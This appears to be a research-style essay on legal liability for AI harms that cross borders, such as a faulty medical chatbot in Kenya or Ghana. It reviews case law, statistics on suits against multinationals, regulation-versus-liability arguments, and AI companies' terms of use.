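The original directive would have helped some victims of AI more than others. It covers supply chains, which include contractors who employ people to label violent images. On the customer's side, it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of products, not a clinic's use of a symptom checker. A patient given a wrong diagnosis would have had to argue that the error came from the developer's own operations, and nobody knows whether a court would have agreed.

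One objection to home-court liability is that voters in the home country gain little from it, so their government will always be tempted to repeal it. The EU withdrew its rule before any company had to comply with it. Supporters can answer that foreign victims don't always need a special statute, because California's courts already have jurisdiction over Californian companies and ordinary negligence law applies regardless of a claimant's nationality. On this view, the main change needed is for judges to send cases away less readily, which is a more modest reform than the treaty or the directive.

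### The case for the place of harm

Those who favor applying the law of the place of harm first appeal to sovereignty, arguing that Kenya's own legislature should decide how careful a medical tool must be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the symptom checker misses 8 heart attacks in 100, while an emergency doctor in California misses 3 and the nurse who would otherwise see the patient in a rural Kenyan clinic misses 20. A Californian jury could reasonably call the tool unsafe, while a Kenyan health ministry could reasonably want it in every clinic. If Californian law applied to the tool's use in Kenya, the developer might raise its price or withdraw it, and rural patients would again rely on nurses who miss 20 heart attacks in 100.

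American courts have accepted similar reasoning about ordinary accidents. In *Spinozzi v. ITT Sheraton Corp.* (1999), an Illinois dentist on holiday in Acapulco fell into a maintenance pit at his hotel. Mexican law barred his claim if he had been careless, and Illinois law did not. Judge Richard Posner applied Mexican law because Mexico had the greater interest in deciding how to balance safety against cost in Mexican hotels. Otherwise the hotel would have had to follow the law of each guest's home state or country.

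Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes extended this reasoning to international competition in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. They argued that if American courts apply American law to harm that American companies do abroad, those companies face a cost that foreign rivals in the same market do not. Customers may then buy from a less efficient rival without anyone necessarily being safer.

An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. An American diagnostic tool costs $10 per patient to supply and does $1 of harm on average. A Chinese tool costs $11 and does $2 of harm. If Kenyan law makes each company pay for a tenth of the harm, the American tool sells for $10.10 and the Chinese one for $11.20, and clinics buy the American tool. Now suppose American law applies to the American company alone, and awards and legal fees come to $2 per patient. Its price rises to $12, so clinics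 switch to a tool that costs more to make and does more harm. But they switch only if the American company's liability passes $1.20 per patient. If it paid only for the $1 of harm it does, it would charge $11 and keep the market. The competition argument is therefore stronger against American damages that exceed the harm than against full compensation.

A practising lawyer made a similar point about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people discuss risks from AI. Cecil Abungu and his co-authors had argued there against strict liability for advanced AI, partly because the United States and China are racing to lead the technology and would resist it. The lawyer doubted that the race mattered so much, because a Chinese company that wants to make a lot of money has to sell in the United States and the EU, and would be liable for harm it caused there on the same terms as an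 American company.

But the lawyer argued that the United States should not let people harmed by AI in China sue in America under standards more favorable to them than China's. American companies would then be held to American standards for harm in China while Chinese companies were held to lower ones, because American courts would generally lack personal jurisdiction (power over a particular defendant) for injuries that a Chinese company caused outside the United States.

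Abungu replied that governments want AI companies to have offices in their countries and worry that strict liability would put them off. He thought Britain's policy showed this. The lawyer answered that under a place-of-harm rule a company gains nothing by moving its headquarters, because it owes the same amount for the same injury wherever it is based. This is an advantage over applying the law of the company's home, which gives a company some reason to leave. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, since a developer that left California would also leave many of its staff and investors.

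The exchange was about China, a large jurisdiction that can protect its own interests. The lawyer also assumed that a company had assets or business in the country where the injury occurred, or in another country that would enforce the first country's judgments. A developer that sells to Kenyan clinics over the internet from California may meet neither condition, so sending the patient to court in Nairobi could leave him with no effective claim anywhere. Slow courts and expensive experts would produce low payouts even in a country whose people wanted strict rules, so low payouts don't show that Kenyans have chosen cheap access over safety.

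The defenders reply that a country can make its own courts effective. It could require any company selling AI to its hospitals to keep a local subsidiary, carry insurance that pays local judgments, or deposit money in advance. The patient could then sue at home, under his own country's law, and collect. These conditions would apply equally to American and Chinese companies. They are more credible in India or Brazil than in a small market, which a developer might leave. They are also hard to apply to a free chatbot that people open in a browser.

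### Shavell's test for regulation

Those who want public bodies to protect victims who cannot sue can draw on an economic test. In a 1984 article, Shavell compared liability with safety regulation and argued that four considerations decide which works better. All four look different when the injury happens abroad.

The better-informed party should decide how much care to take. When a company knows more than a regulator about the risks of its product and the cost of reducing them, liability works better than regulation because it lets the company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for any harm that results. A developer plainly knows more about its model than any ministry does. But it may know much less about conditions at a clinic in rural Kenya, such as which diseases are common there, how patients describe chest pain in Swahili, or whether anyone can check the program's advice.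 A Kenyan health regulator can judge those things better. This is a reason to rely on liability for the design of the model and to give regulators more say over where and how people use it.

Liability also fails when a company cannot pay. For the largest AI developers, this is mainly a problem after a catastrophe, but in a cross-border claim it also matters how much of the company's money the victim's court can reach. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has no assets in Kenya, a Kenyan court with no help from abroad can collect about as little from it as from a bankrupt company. A small local firm that builds its product on a free model may actually lack the money to pay.

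The third consideration, the chance that a company escapes suit, favors regulation most clearly here because distance adds to the usual ways of escaping. A regulator does not need a victim who knows what happened to him, and it can inspect a product before anybody gets hurt. It may have as much trouble as a patient in collecting money from a foreign company, but it can forbid hospitals to buy the product or order internet providers to block it, which a private claimant usually cannot do.

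Shavell's last consideration is the cost of running each system. Lawsuits cost money only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must pay its inspectors even when nothing goes wrong, so liability is cheaper when accidents are rare. But a cross-border lawsuit is expensive for each person it helps. It would also be very expensive for nearly 200 countries to each build an agency able to test frontier models. Small countries could share the expense, as many already do for medicines by relying on the World Health Organization or a larger country's regulator to assess drugs.

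Shavell thought it was often best for a country to use both regulation and liability, with regulation setting a minimum and liability giving companies a reason to do more. For AI harm abroad, his test supports relying more on regulation than it would inside the United States, mainly because companies can escape suit more easily. The test assumes, though, that the regulator exists and does its job.

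### The Lawfare exchange

*Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security, published a direct exchange between the two sides of this question. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that tort law has an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in governing frontier AI. Lawsuits can help fill the gap until the United States has proper regulation, and afterward they would still do some things that regulators do badly. Courts can judge a new technology case by case, without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies find many courts in different states harder to influence than one agency. A company that breaks a safety rule would also risk paying damages on top of its fine.

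If they had to choose, however, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation. Victims may never find out that AI was involved, as when a criminal uses it to steal someone's bank password. Cases take years or even decades, and most settle without producing a precedent. Negligence law can also discourage a developer from investigating its own risks, since a written record may later help a claimant. They add that liability works through a company's own estimate of the danger, so the companies most eager to release may be those that most underestimate it. They mention harm spread across several jurisdictions only in passing, as a practical obstacle to suing.

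Weil answered that liability should be at the center, because the basic problem is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax works well because carbon dioxide emissions can be measured. Nobody can yet measure the risk that a particular training decision adds, but a court can often trace an injury to its cause afterward. A jury also has better information than a regulator had, since it has seen how the system failed. Regulators can't write rules that make very capable AI safe when no one knows how to do it, but strict liability would at least reward developers for finding out.

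Weil replied to the complaint that courts are slow by arguing that legislatures could set the liability rules in advance, because companies change their behavior when they expect to have to pay. His answer to overconfident developers is the insurance requirement.

Both articles are about American tort law, and neither considers a claimant in Nairobi. Such a claimant is a harder case for Weil. If developers take care because they expect to pay for harm, a developer that expects to pay for 1% of the harm it does in Kenya has almost none of the incentive he describes. His reasoning would then support either making the developer's home courts more open to Kenyans or regulating developers. His criticism of regulators applies with even more force abroad, because an agency in a small country has fewer specialists and less access to the developer than an American one would.

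### Insurance and the limits of public bodies

The lawyer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested another way to deal with claims too small to litigate. Abungu and his co-authors preferred fault-based liability in which the company must prove it was careful, as airlines must after an accident. The lawyer thought cars were a better comparison. The damages from a plane crash are large enough to justify the expense of a long trial, but most AI injuries will be more ordinary. Someone who breaks a leg and misses a few weeks' wages because of an AI system might lose $50,000 to $100,000. Even with the burden of proof reversed, it would not be worth that person's while to litigate how a complex model works.

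The lawyer would therefore require businesses that use AI to carry insurance that pays without proof of fault. This would also help people outside the large jurisdictions, though the lawyer did not discuss that advantage. A Kenyan clinic's insurer is in Kenya, or at least answers to a Kenyan regulator, so a patient could collect without going abroad. The insurer could charge clinics more for using a tool with a bad record, and the tool's developer would lose sales. This would put indirect pressure on the developer, but clinics would bear the cost first.

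Plans of this kind, like regulation, need a government that can run them, and the countries where victims cannot sue may not have one. A state that can't afford to run its courts properly may not be able to afford an AI regulator either. The regulator may also be easier to influence than a judge, especially in a country that hopes an AI company will open an office there. Regulators in large jurisdictions have more expertise, but their governments set them up to protect people in those jurisdictions.

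Supporters of public bodies can answer that a regulator has to succeed far less often than claimants do. For lawsuits to protect patients across Kenya, many injured people must each find a lawyer, prove a case and collect. One order to repair a product or take it off the market protects all those patients, and neighboring countries can copy it. But an order does not compensate anyone already hurt, and a fine usually goes to the treasury. Someone who cares mainly about compensation would need to add insurance or a fund.

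### The facts in dispute

People who hold these views disagree about fairness, but many of them would also change their recommendations if they agreed on the facts. The argument for home courts depends most on how often cross-border claims succeed. If victims of mines and chemical plants have regularly won or settled in the company's home country, AI companies already have reason to fear foreign claimants. If most judges dismiss such cases, the reason matters. The home-court view remains reasonably strong if the obstacle is a rule that a legislature could repeal, such as forum non conveniens. But the cost of proving what a model did and low damages under local law would remain after any such reform.

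Those who think victims should sue where the harm occurred need to show that courts there can make a foreign developer appear and pay. A few examples of plaintiffs in middle-income countries collecting on such judgments would help their case more than any argument about sovereignty.

Helping victims who cannot sue is more urgent if companies often leave out safeguards where nobody sues them, because each barrier to a claim then reduces people's safety as well as their chance of compensation. Public bodies can replace lawsuits only if they act against foreign companies in practice. Evidence that they do would be developers changing or withdrawing products because an authority outside the large jurisdictions told them to, and injured people receiving money.

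## How often cross-border claims against multinationals have succeeded

People have been suing multinationals over injuries in other countries for more than forty years, after oil spills, plane crashes, dam collapses and murders. Nobody has counted all of these claims. The best statistics cover one American statute, under which few plaintiffs received money. Some large groups of claimants in London and Chicago have done much better, mostly by settling.

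### Three hundred cases under one statute

Lawyers hardly used the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 US law on violations of international law, until 1980. That year, an appeals court allowed the family of a Paraguayan teenager to sue the police official who had tortured him to death. The trial court awarded the family nearly $10.4 million, but they never collected it (Kenney 2015, *Measuring Transnational Human Rights*).

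Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle (2022), in *Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?*, built a database of every suit under the statute that led to a published opinion. In a summary for the Transnational Litigation Blog (2022), they report 531 opinions between 1789 and June 2021, which they grouped into 300 lines of cases because one dispute can produce several opinions.

| Outcome | Lines of cases | Share of 300 |
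|---|---|---|
| Judgment for the plaintiffs | 52 | 17% |
| Money judgment that stood | 25 | 8% |
| Award apparently collected, and only in part | 6 | 2% |
| Settlement before a judgment on the merits | 33 | 11% |

The 52 include the 25 money judgments, six of which were collected. If every settlement included money, plaintiffs received money in about 39 of the 300 cases, or 13%.

These figures include suits against dictators, generals and police officers, who are often harder to collect from than an oil company. Companies accounted for more than half of the settlements, or at least 17. Kenney counted suits from 1980 to 2015 under this statute and the related Torture Victim Protection Act, excluding frivolous suits and those brought without a lawyer. Of about 325 resolved cases, at least 127 had a corporate defendant. The two datasets cover different periods and follow different rules, but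 together they suggest that very roughly one in eight corporate suits ended in a settlement.

Judgments against companies were much rarer. Kenney found three in 35 years. The first was a jury verdict for a man whom Bangladeshi police had tortured at his employer's request, but an appeals court overturned it. In the second, the plaintiffs won an $80 million judgment against a shipping company over human trafficking involving the Cuban government, but they withdrew after the company appeared in court to resist enforcement. The third was for workers trafficked on temporary visas in Connecticut, so the harm took place inside the United States.

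Most settlements are confidential. Kenney could find the amounts of five from 2004 to 2013, which totalled about $49 million. The oil company Unocal reportedly paid $30 million to villagers who accused it of complicity in forced labour on a pipeline in Myanmar. In a smaller settlement, a security contractor in Iraq paid $100,000 for each person killed and $20,000 to $30,000 for each person injured.

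About 220 of Kenney's 325 cases failed at the pleading stage, when a judge decides whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if they were true. By comparison, defendants file a motion to dismiss in only about 6% of all federal civil cases. Plaintiffs won about 63% of the 56 cases that ended in a trial or a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant never appears. Default judgments outnumbered trials, which helps explain why plaintiffs collected so little of the money they were awarded.

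Both studies found the same two main reasons for failure before 2013. Judges held either that the conduct did not violate international law in a way the statute covered, or that the defendant had immunity as a government or an official. Neither reason would apply to the Nairobi patient, who would be suing a private company for negligence, so the 13% figure is a poor forecast for AI claims. Kenney also found that judges almost never dismissed these human rights suits under forum non conveniens, but they have often dismissed foreigners' ordinary injury claims on that ground.

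### How the Supreme Court closed the statute

In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians alleged that an oil company had helped their government kill, beat and arrest people who protested against the company's operations. The US Supreme Court ruled against them because all the relevant conduct took place abroad. It held that a claim had to "touch and concern" the United States with sufficient force, and that a foreign company's mere presence there was not enough.

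The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that of the 40 suits then pending, judges dismissed about 70% because of *Kiobel*'s territorial limit and another 10% for other reasons. Kenney found errors in a Chamber study of the cases after *Kiobel* and calculated that the overall dismissal rate was about the same as in earlier periods. The decision may have changed the grounds for dismissal more than the likelihood of it. It may also have discouraged plaintiffs from filing weaker suits, which would keep the rate steady even if the law had become harsher for plaintiffs.

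Because *Kiobel* concerned a foreign defendant, human rights lawyers hoped that American companies would still be liable for what they did abroad. The Supreme Court disappointed them in 2021 in *Nestlé*, a case about child slavery in the cocoa trade, by ruling that general decision-making at an American headquarters was not enough to support a claim. But Hathaway points out in *Nestlé USA, Inc. v. Doe and Cargill, Inc. v. Doe* that five justices also made clear that American companies had no special exemption from the Alien Tort Statute. Plaintiffs might still succeed if they could show specific wrongdoing inside the United States.

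Members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system at its California offices and sold it to the Chinese authorities, who used it to find, arrest and torture them. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended their claim under the Alien Tort Statute by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The majority held that courts may not create any new right to sue under the statute, which leaves only the claims familiar to lawyers in the 1780s, concerning piracy, ambassadors and promises of safe passage. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not reach people who merely help a torturer. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, wrote about the ruling in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

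In a footnote, the majority cited Ewell and colleagues to say that few plaintiffs win final judgments but "many more" obtain large settlements. That is true of suits against companies, although 33 settlements in more than two centuries is not many. Some also took many years. Indonesian villagers sued ExxonMobil in 2001 over killings and torture by soldiers guarding its gas operations, and settled in 2023, shortly before trial.

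*Cisco* may also undo a rare victory at trial. In November 2024, a jury awarded $42 million to three men tortured at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, in a verdict against CACI, a private contractor that had worked closely with the US government (Pate, *Aberration of Accountability*). CACI (2026) has since argued on appeal that *Cisco* rules out the men's claims.

Victims of other kinds of harm lose less from the ruling. Livshiz, Harkness and George (2026) warn companies in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* that plaintiffs can still use a federal trafficking statute, state tort law or foreign law. All three work at Freshfields, which defends companies, so they have no obvious reason to play down a victory for defendants.

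### Europe and Canada

García Esteban and Patz (2021) tried to list every civil case in an EU member state over human rights abuses or environmental harm that a company had allegedly caused outside the EU. Their report, *Suing Goliath*, was written for the European Coalition for Corporate Justice, which campaigns for stricter rules. They found eight actions for damages, including two in France and two in the Netherlands, seven actions for court orders, and seven other proceedings, some of which had not yet reached court. Only two cases had produced judgments in the claimants' favour, both against Shell in the Netherlands, and no final judgment had ever ordered an EU company to pay compensation.

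Several of those cases were still open in 2021, and the later results have not improved the record much. In 2024, a Dutch appeals court overturned one of the two Shell judgments, which had ordered the company to cut carbon emissions. In 2025, a German court rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim that the energy company RWE should help pay to protect his home from a glacial lake, although the court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable.

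A losing claimant may also have to pay the other side's legal costs. In the 1980s the Swedish mining company Boliden sent 20,000 tons of waste to a contractor in Arica, Chile, which dumped it in the open. Families moved into new social housing nearby in 1994, and many later fell ill. When 796 of them sued in Sweden, the trial court found that Boliden had been negligent in continuing to use the contractor but could not have foreseen that people would live there. The appeal court ruled that the claim was too late because the ten-year limit ran from the dumping, not the illness. The claimants had to pay €3.2 million in legal costs, or about €4,000 each.

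There seems to be no equally complete count for England or Canada. *Multinational Human Rights Litigation in the UK* (2021) traces how English law came to recognize that a parent company can owe a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary's operations. That duty has helped claimants in several of the cases below, but other claimants have lost. Kenyan tea workers attacked during the violence after the 2007 election failed to show that Unilever's British parent company owed them a duty. Sierra Leoneans lost at trial against the mining company African Minerals over police violence, and Nigerians who sued Shell over a 2011 offshore spill missed the legal time limit.

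Canadian judges dismissed several early cases, including a 1998 case over a Canadian company's mine in Guyana and one over the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh. Since 2019, three prominent suits against mining companies have settled, two over shootings and other violence in Guatemala and one over forced labour in Eritrea.

### Eight cases

The following cases differ in what happened and how much claimants received. The years run from the first suit in the company's home court to the result shown.

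| Case | Home court | Years | Claimants | Result | Per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, India | New York, which sent the case to India | 4 | About 573,000 people received awards | $470 million settlement in India, 1989 | About $820 |
| Trafigura waste, Côte d'Ivoire | London | 3 | About 30,000 | £30 million settlement, 2009 | About £1,000 |
| Shell, Bodo oil spills, Nigeria | London | 3 | 15,600 | £55 million settlement, 2015 | About £2,200, plus £20 million for the community |
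| Shell, three other spills, Nigeria | The Hague | 14 | Four farmers and a campaign group | €15 million settlement for three communities, 2022 | Not public |
| Vedanta copper mine, Zambia | London | 5 | About 2,500 | Settlement, 2021 | Not public |
| BHP, Mariana dam, Brazil | London | 7 | About 620,000 | Judgment that BHP is liable, 2025 | Left for a later trial |
| Chiquita, Colombia | Florida | 17 | 16 relatives of eight murdered men | $38.3 million verdict, 2024 | About $2.4 million awarded |
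| Boeing 737 MAX, Ethiopia | Chicago | 6 to first verdict | Families of 157 dead | Mostly confidential settlements | $28.45 million in the first verdict, 2025 |

The Bhopal case was the largest and paid the least per person. In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary and killed thousands of people. India passed a law allowing its government to represent all the victims, and the government sued in New York. In 1986, a judge there sent the case to India under forum non conveniens. The government had asked for more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million, and Union Carbide's share price rose after the settlement was announced. Interest and a weaker rupee later allowed India to roughly double the payments in local currency. In 2023, India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

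Payment per claimant does not by itself show how much of the harm a company paid for, because £1,000 may be fair for a week's illness but far too little for a lasting injury. After Trafigura's waste was dumped around Abidjan in 2006, the company denied that the waste could have caused anything worse than flu-like symptoms, while Ivorian authorities blamed it for at least 15 deaths. A group that falsely claimed to represent the victims got hold of some of the settlement money, and about 6,000 people who had settled received nothing.

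Legal fees can increase the deterrent effect of a case in which victims receive little, because a company deciding how careful to be would count those fees as well as the compensation. In the Trafigura case, the claimants' lawyers presented a bill of about £105 million, more than three times the compensation, although the courts reduced the amount they could recover.

Two pipeline leaks in 2008 ruined the creeks where people in Bodo fished. According to their lawyers, Shell's Nigerian subsidiary first offered the whole community about £4,000. It paid £55 million after the claimants sued in London. The Dutch case took much longer because Shell contested almost everything, including whether a campaign group could represent the farmers. In 2021, the appeal court held the Nigerian subsidiary liable for two of the spills under a Nigerian strict liability rule that applied even if saboteurs had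 probably caused them. It did not hold the parent company liable for damages. Two more Nigerian communities, Ogale and Bille, have been suing Shell in London since 2015. In 2025, a judge ruled that the company could be liable for old spills it had failed to clean up.

Zambian villagers sued Vedanta, a London-based mining group, over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. In 2019, the UK Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that a parent company may owe a duty of care if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant part of a subsidiary's business. The villagers later settled, but the public can't tell whether they received enough to deter other companies.

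The Mariana dam in Brazil, owned by a joint venture between BHP and the Brazilian company Vale, collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people. In November 2025, an English judge applied Brazilian law and found BHP liable as a polluter and for negligence, because it should have known the dam was unsafe. BHP said it would appeal. The judge also upheld many of the waivers signed by people who had already accepted compensation in Brazil, which will reduce the number who can recover damages in London.

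American juries awarded far more per person, as in the case that families brought against Chiquita. The company had pleaded guilty in 2007 to paying a Colombian paramilitary group that the United States had designated as terrorist. Its payments to the group totaled about $1.7 million. Judges dismissed the families' claims under the Alien Tort Statute but allowed their claims under Colombian law, and the jury based its verdict on those. Chiquita said it would appeal, and thousands of other relatives still had claims pending.

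Boeing's case is the closest of the eight to a claim over a faulty AI model. Software on the 737 MAX pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor gave a bad reading, which led to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian crash, and the families gave up punitive damages. The first verdict, of $28.45 million, went to the family of an Indian woman. The press reported early settlements of $1.2 million or more per victim over the Indonesian crash.

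### What the successful claimants had going for them

Most of these claims began with an undeniable event, such as a burst dam or a plane crash. The Vedanta case is a partial exception, since the villagers complained of pollution over many years, but they could point to one mine. After an identifiable event, people know they have a claim, and they and their lawyers have a date and a place to investigate.

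Many people also suffered similar losses at the same time. Proving that Shell's pipeline leaked costs about the same for one fisherman as for 15,600, and a law firm can recover its costs from a large group even if each member is owed only £2,200. The firms in the English cases worked for a share of the proceeds or a success fee, and an investment fund lent hundreds of millions of dollars to the firm suing BHP. The Chiquita and Boeing cases did not need so many claimants, because in the United States a murder or a fatal crash can by itself justify the cost of a trial.

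Private lawsuits were more effective where a public authority had investigated first. In several cases, official findings or company admissions had already established much of the fault. American prosecutors had obtained a guilty plea from Chiquita. Crash investigators had explained what went wrong with the 737 MAX, and Boeing had admitted in a criminal settlement that its employees misled regulators. Shell's subsidiary accepted responsibility for the Bodo leaks before the claimants went to court, and the parties argued mainly about how much oil had escaped.

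The claimants also had to connect the harm to a company whose assets the court could reach. In the English cases, they had to show how far the parent company had controlled the risk. An AI developer that serves users directly would find it harder to blame a subsidiary, since its own staff built and tested the model.

But the Nairobi patient would lack most of the other advantages. A wrong diagnosis at one clinic looks like an ordinary medical mistake. A single fault in the model might cause a thousand such errors at different clinics, but no patient would know about the others, and no one would investigate. His position would be closer to that of the Boeing families if a regulator or the developer announced the fault.

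Claims with these features can still fail. The people of Arica lost even though the pile of toxic waste was known, hundreds of people had similar claims, and a court had recognised the company's own negligence. Choosing cases because they are well known makes success look more common than it is.

### What the figures leave out

The American and European counts include only people who sued, so they leave out harm that never led to a claim. In Abidjan, more than 100,000 people sought medical care after the dumping, but only about 30,000 joined the London case. Many of the others may have had only mild symptoms, or may have received some of the roughly $200 million that Trafigura paid the Ivorian government in 2007. The number of people who never sue could be far higher where an injury attracts less attention.

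If the 13% of Alien Tort Statute suits that produced any money recovered half of the plaintiffs' losses, and all the suits involved equal harm, defendants would have paid for 6.5% of the harm in the suits. That is below the 8% at which the developer in the earlier example extended its safety measure abroad. If only one injury in ten led to a suit, defendants would have paid for less than 1% of the total harm. The share of injuries that lead to a suit is the assumption that matters most, and nobody has a good estimate of it. It may be close to 100% for a crash like the one in Ethiopia, where every family could sue in America.

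The counts also miss some successes. A company may pay after receiving a lawyer's letter, before anyone sues. Ewell and colleagues' database includes only suits with a published opinion, so it omits those settled before a judge wrote one. Kenney excluded cases that plaintiffs dropped after a favourable ruling, some of which had probably settled privately.

Lawyers who work for a share of the award tend to take strong cases, which should raise the success rate. Human rights groups sometimes take weak ones. Aristova (2025) notes in *Strategic Business and Human Rights Litigation* that such suits often aim to change wider norms as well as obtain a remedy for the claimants. A group with that aim may accept a case it expects to lose. A low success rate could therefore reflect either hostile courts or campaigners' willingness to bring cases they are likely to lose.

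Workers and members of affected communities brought eight in ten of the 200 prominent lawsuits against companies that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre profiled. Consumers were among the rest. The record therefore also offers less evidence about people who use a product, as most of those at risk from a chatbot do, than about people who live beside a mine.

### Whether companies became more careful

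There is little evidence that these suits made companies safer. Kenney writes that costly settlements and legal fees put pressure on companies to change, but counts lawsuits and payments rather than measuring conduct. Ewell and colleagues interviewed participants in Alien Tort Statute cases, some of whom valued the suits for contributing to better practices. Ewell and colleagues themselves suggest only that the litigation "perhaps" helped motivate companies to take human rights more seriously. People who have spent years on a lawsuit may also be inclined to think it did some good.

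The clearest example of a claim directly changing a company's conduct is the Dutch Shell case, in which the appeal court ordered the parent and its subsidiary to install a leak detection system on one pipeline. That change required a specific order, whereas a settlement that only requires payment leaves the company to decide whether prevention would be cheaper next time.

Some of the other changes probably owe more to regulators and investors. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months, until Boeing had rewritten the software, while the families' lawsuits were still at an early stage. The repair protected passengers everywhere. In mining, Vale had another dam collapse at Brumadinho in January 2019, a little over three years after Mariana, killing 270 people. The English suit over Mariana was only two months old and had had little time to influence anyone, but Vale already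 faced enormous claims in Brazil. Investors, the UN's environment programme and an industry body then published a global safety standard for such dams in 2020.

Lawsuits may have had more effect on compensation. BHP, Vale and their joint venture signed an agreement worth about $30 billion with the Brazilian authorities in October 2024, four days after the English trial opened. They had been negotiating for years, so the timing is weak evidence that the trial prompted the agreement, but a company facing a large claim in London had good reason to settle in Brazil first.

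Liability can also encourage companies to distance themselves from a danger instead of reducing it. García Esteban and Patz point out that, according to the Dutch court, the parent company's duty of care began when the parent started to intervene in its subsidiary's operations. They fear that companies will respond by supervising their subsidiaries less. Shell sold its onshore Nigerian subsidiary to a mostly local group in 2025. Shell said the sale would simplify its business, and lawsuits were only one of several problems there. But future victims of the subsidiary's pipelines may no longer have a parent company in London to sue.

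Better data could settle much of this. Researchers would need injury data collected independently of lawsuits, such as hospital or accident records, to see what share of victims brought claims. They would also need the amounts of confidential settlements, which courts or insurers could release without naming the parties.

Researchers could test whether liability improves safety by comparing companies' safety records before and after major rulings. In 2019, the *Vedanta* decision made English parent companies easier to sue but did not directly affect Canadian and Australian rivals working in the same countries. If the liability incentive works across borders, accidents and pollution at mines with English parents should have fallen after 2019 relative to those at their rivals' mines. The study would need comparable safety records from both groups for several years before and after the ruling,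 and would have to account for companies that sold their most dangerous mines.

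## What stops a claimant abroad, from terms of use to collecting the award

Esi, a hypothetical market trader in Kumasi, Ghana, takes two drugs for high blood pressure. When her back starts to hurt, she asks a chatbot whether she can also take a strong dose of ibuprofen every day for a month, and the chatbot's answer is yes. The combination can damage the kidneys, and hers fail. Dialysis at $10,000 a year for 14 years and lost earnings of $3,000 a year for 20 years bring her loss to $200,000. A company in San Francisco built the model and runs the chatbot. Unlike the fishermen of Bodo, Esi has a contract with the company she wants to sue.

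### The terms of use

Esi had to accept the company's terms before she could ask her question. Shaaban, Luccioni and Birhane (2026) studied the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint. They note that such terms are legally binding even though people do not understand them well.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply in Ghana, as they do almost everywhere outside Europe. They require a user to settle disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, unless she opts out within 30 days of opening her account, when few people are thinking about suing. She also gives up jury trials and class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. But the hearing takes place by video if possible, so a claimant in Ghana would not have to fly to California. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar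 claims within 90 days, the arbitration firm handles them in batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch.

The other developers let users go to court, but the court is usually far away. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow suits only in San Francisco and require users to give up any claims under the laws of other jurisdictions. Google (2026) requires users under the American version of its terms to sue in Santa Clara County, California. DeepSeek's *DSeek Terms of Use* (2026) apply mainland Chinese law and let either side sue where the company has its registered office. DeepSeek publishes the same clauses under both of its brand names.

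| Company | Where a user outside Europe can claim | Governing law | Most the company will pay (the greater amount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration, or San Francisco courts after opting out | California | $100 or 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic | San Francisco courts | California | $100 or 6 months' fees |
| Google, American version | Santa Clara County courts | California | $200 or 12 months' fees |
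| DeepSeek | Court at the company's registered office | Mainland China | $100 or 12 months' fees |

Meta's terms seem more generous. *You aren't forced into binding arbitration in case of disputes*, Agnes's contribution to a site that reviews terms of service, quotes a clause from Facebook's terms that lets consumers sue in their own country under its law. ConductAtlas' *Dispute Resolution and Governing Law* describes the same clause. Another ConductAtlas page, *Forum Selection and Governing Law*, states that Meta's users can sue only in California, but that page is a summary, and the quoted wording is better evidence.

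Europeans get better terms from the same companies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow consumers to sue in their local courts under local law and contain no arbitration clause. Anthropic's European terms make Irish law the default but allow consumers to use their own courts and laws. In those terms, Anthropic also accepts unlimited liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Google also lets EU and Swiss users sue in local courts under local law, according to ConductAtlas' *Governing Law and Dispute Resolution*. Much of the difference comes from EU law, which lets consumers sue at home and makes unfair terms unenforceable against them.

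Courts may not enforce all of the harsher terms either. All four companies in the table limit their liability only as far as the applicable law allows. California's courts generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence, so the $100 cap might not protect a developer that knew about the ibuprofen fault and ignored it. China's Civil Code voids terms that excuse a party from liability for physically injuring the other, which puts DeepSeek's cap in doubt under the law DeepSeek chose. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court refused to hold a woman in British Columbia to Facebook's clause requiring users to sue in California. It was a privacy case, and the court relied partly on the fact that consumers cannot negotiate such terms, which a Ghanaian judge could also do.

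The terms do not bind people who never accepted them. If Esi had asked the question for her mother, who then took the pills, her mother could ordinarily ignore both the arbitration clause and the cap. But she also could not rely on the clause that names San Francisco as the place for trial. That clause helps a user because a company that chose San Francisco in its own contract will struggle to persuade an American judge that the city is an inconvenient place for the trial. The Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that parties to such a clause give up that argument.

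### Finding the right company

A parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiary's debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a parent is liable only if it abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud, or if it itself took part in the wrong.

This rule would matter little to Esi if she had used ChatGPT, because her contract would be with OpenAI's American operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC. A French user's contract is with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, so he might have to show separately that the American company was at fault in building the model.

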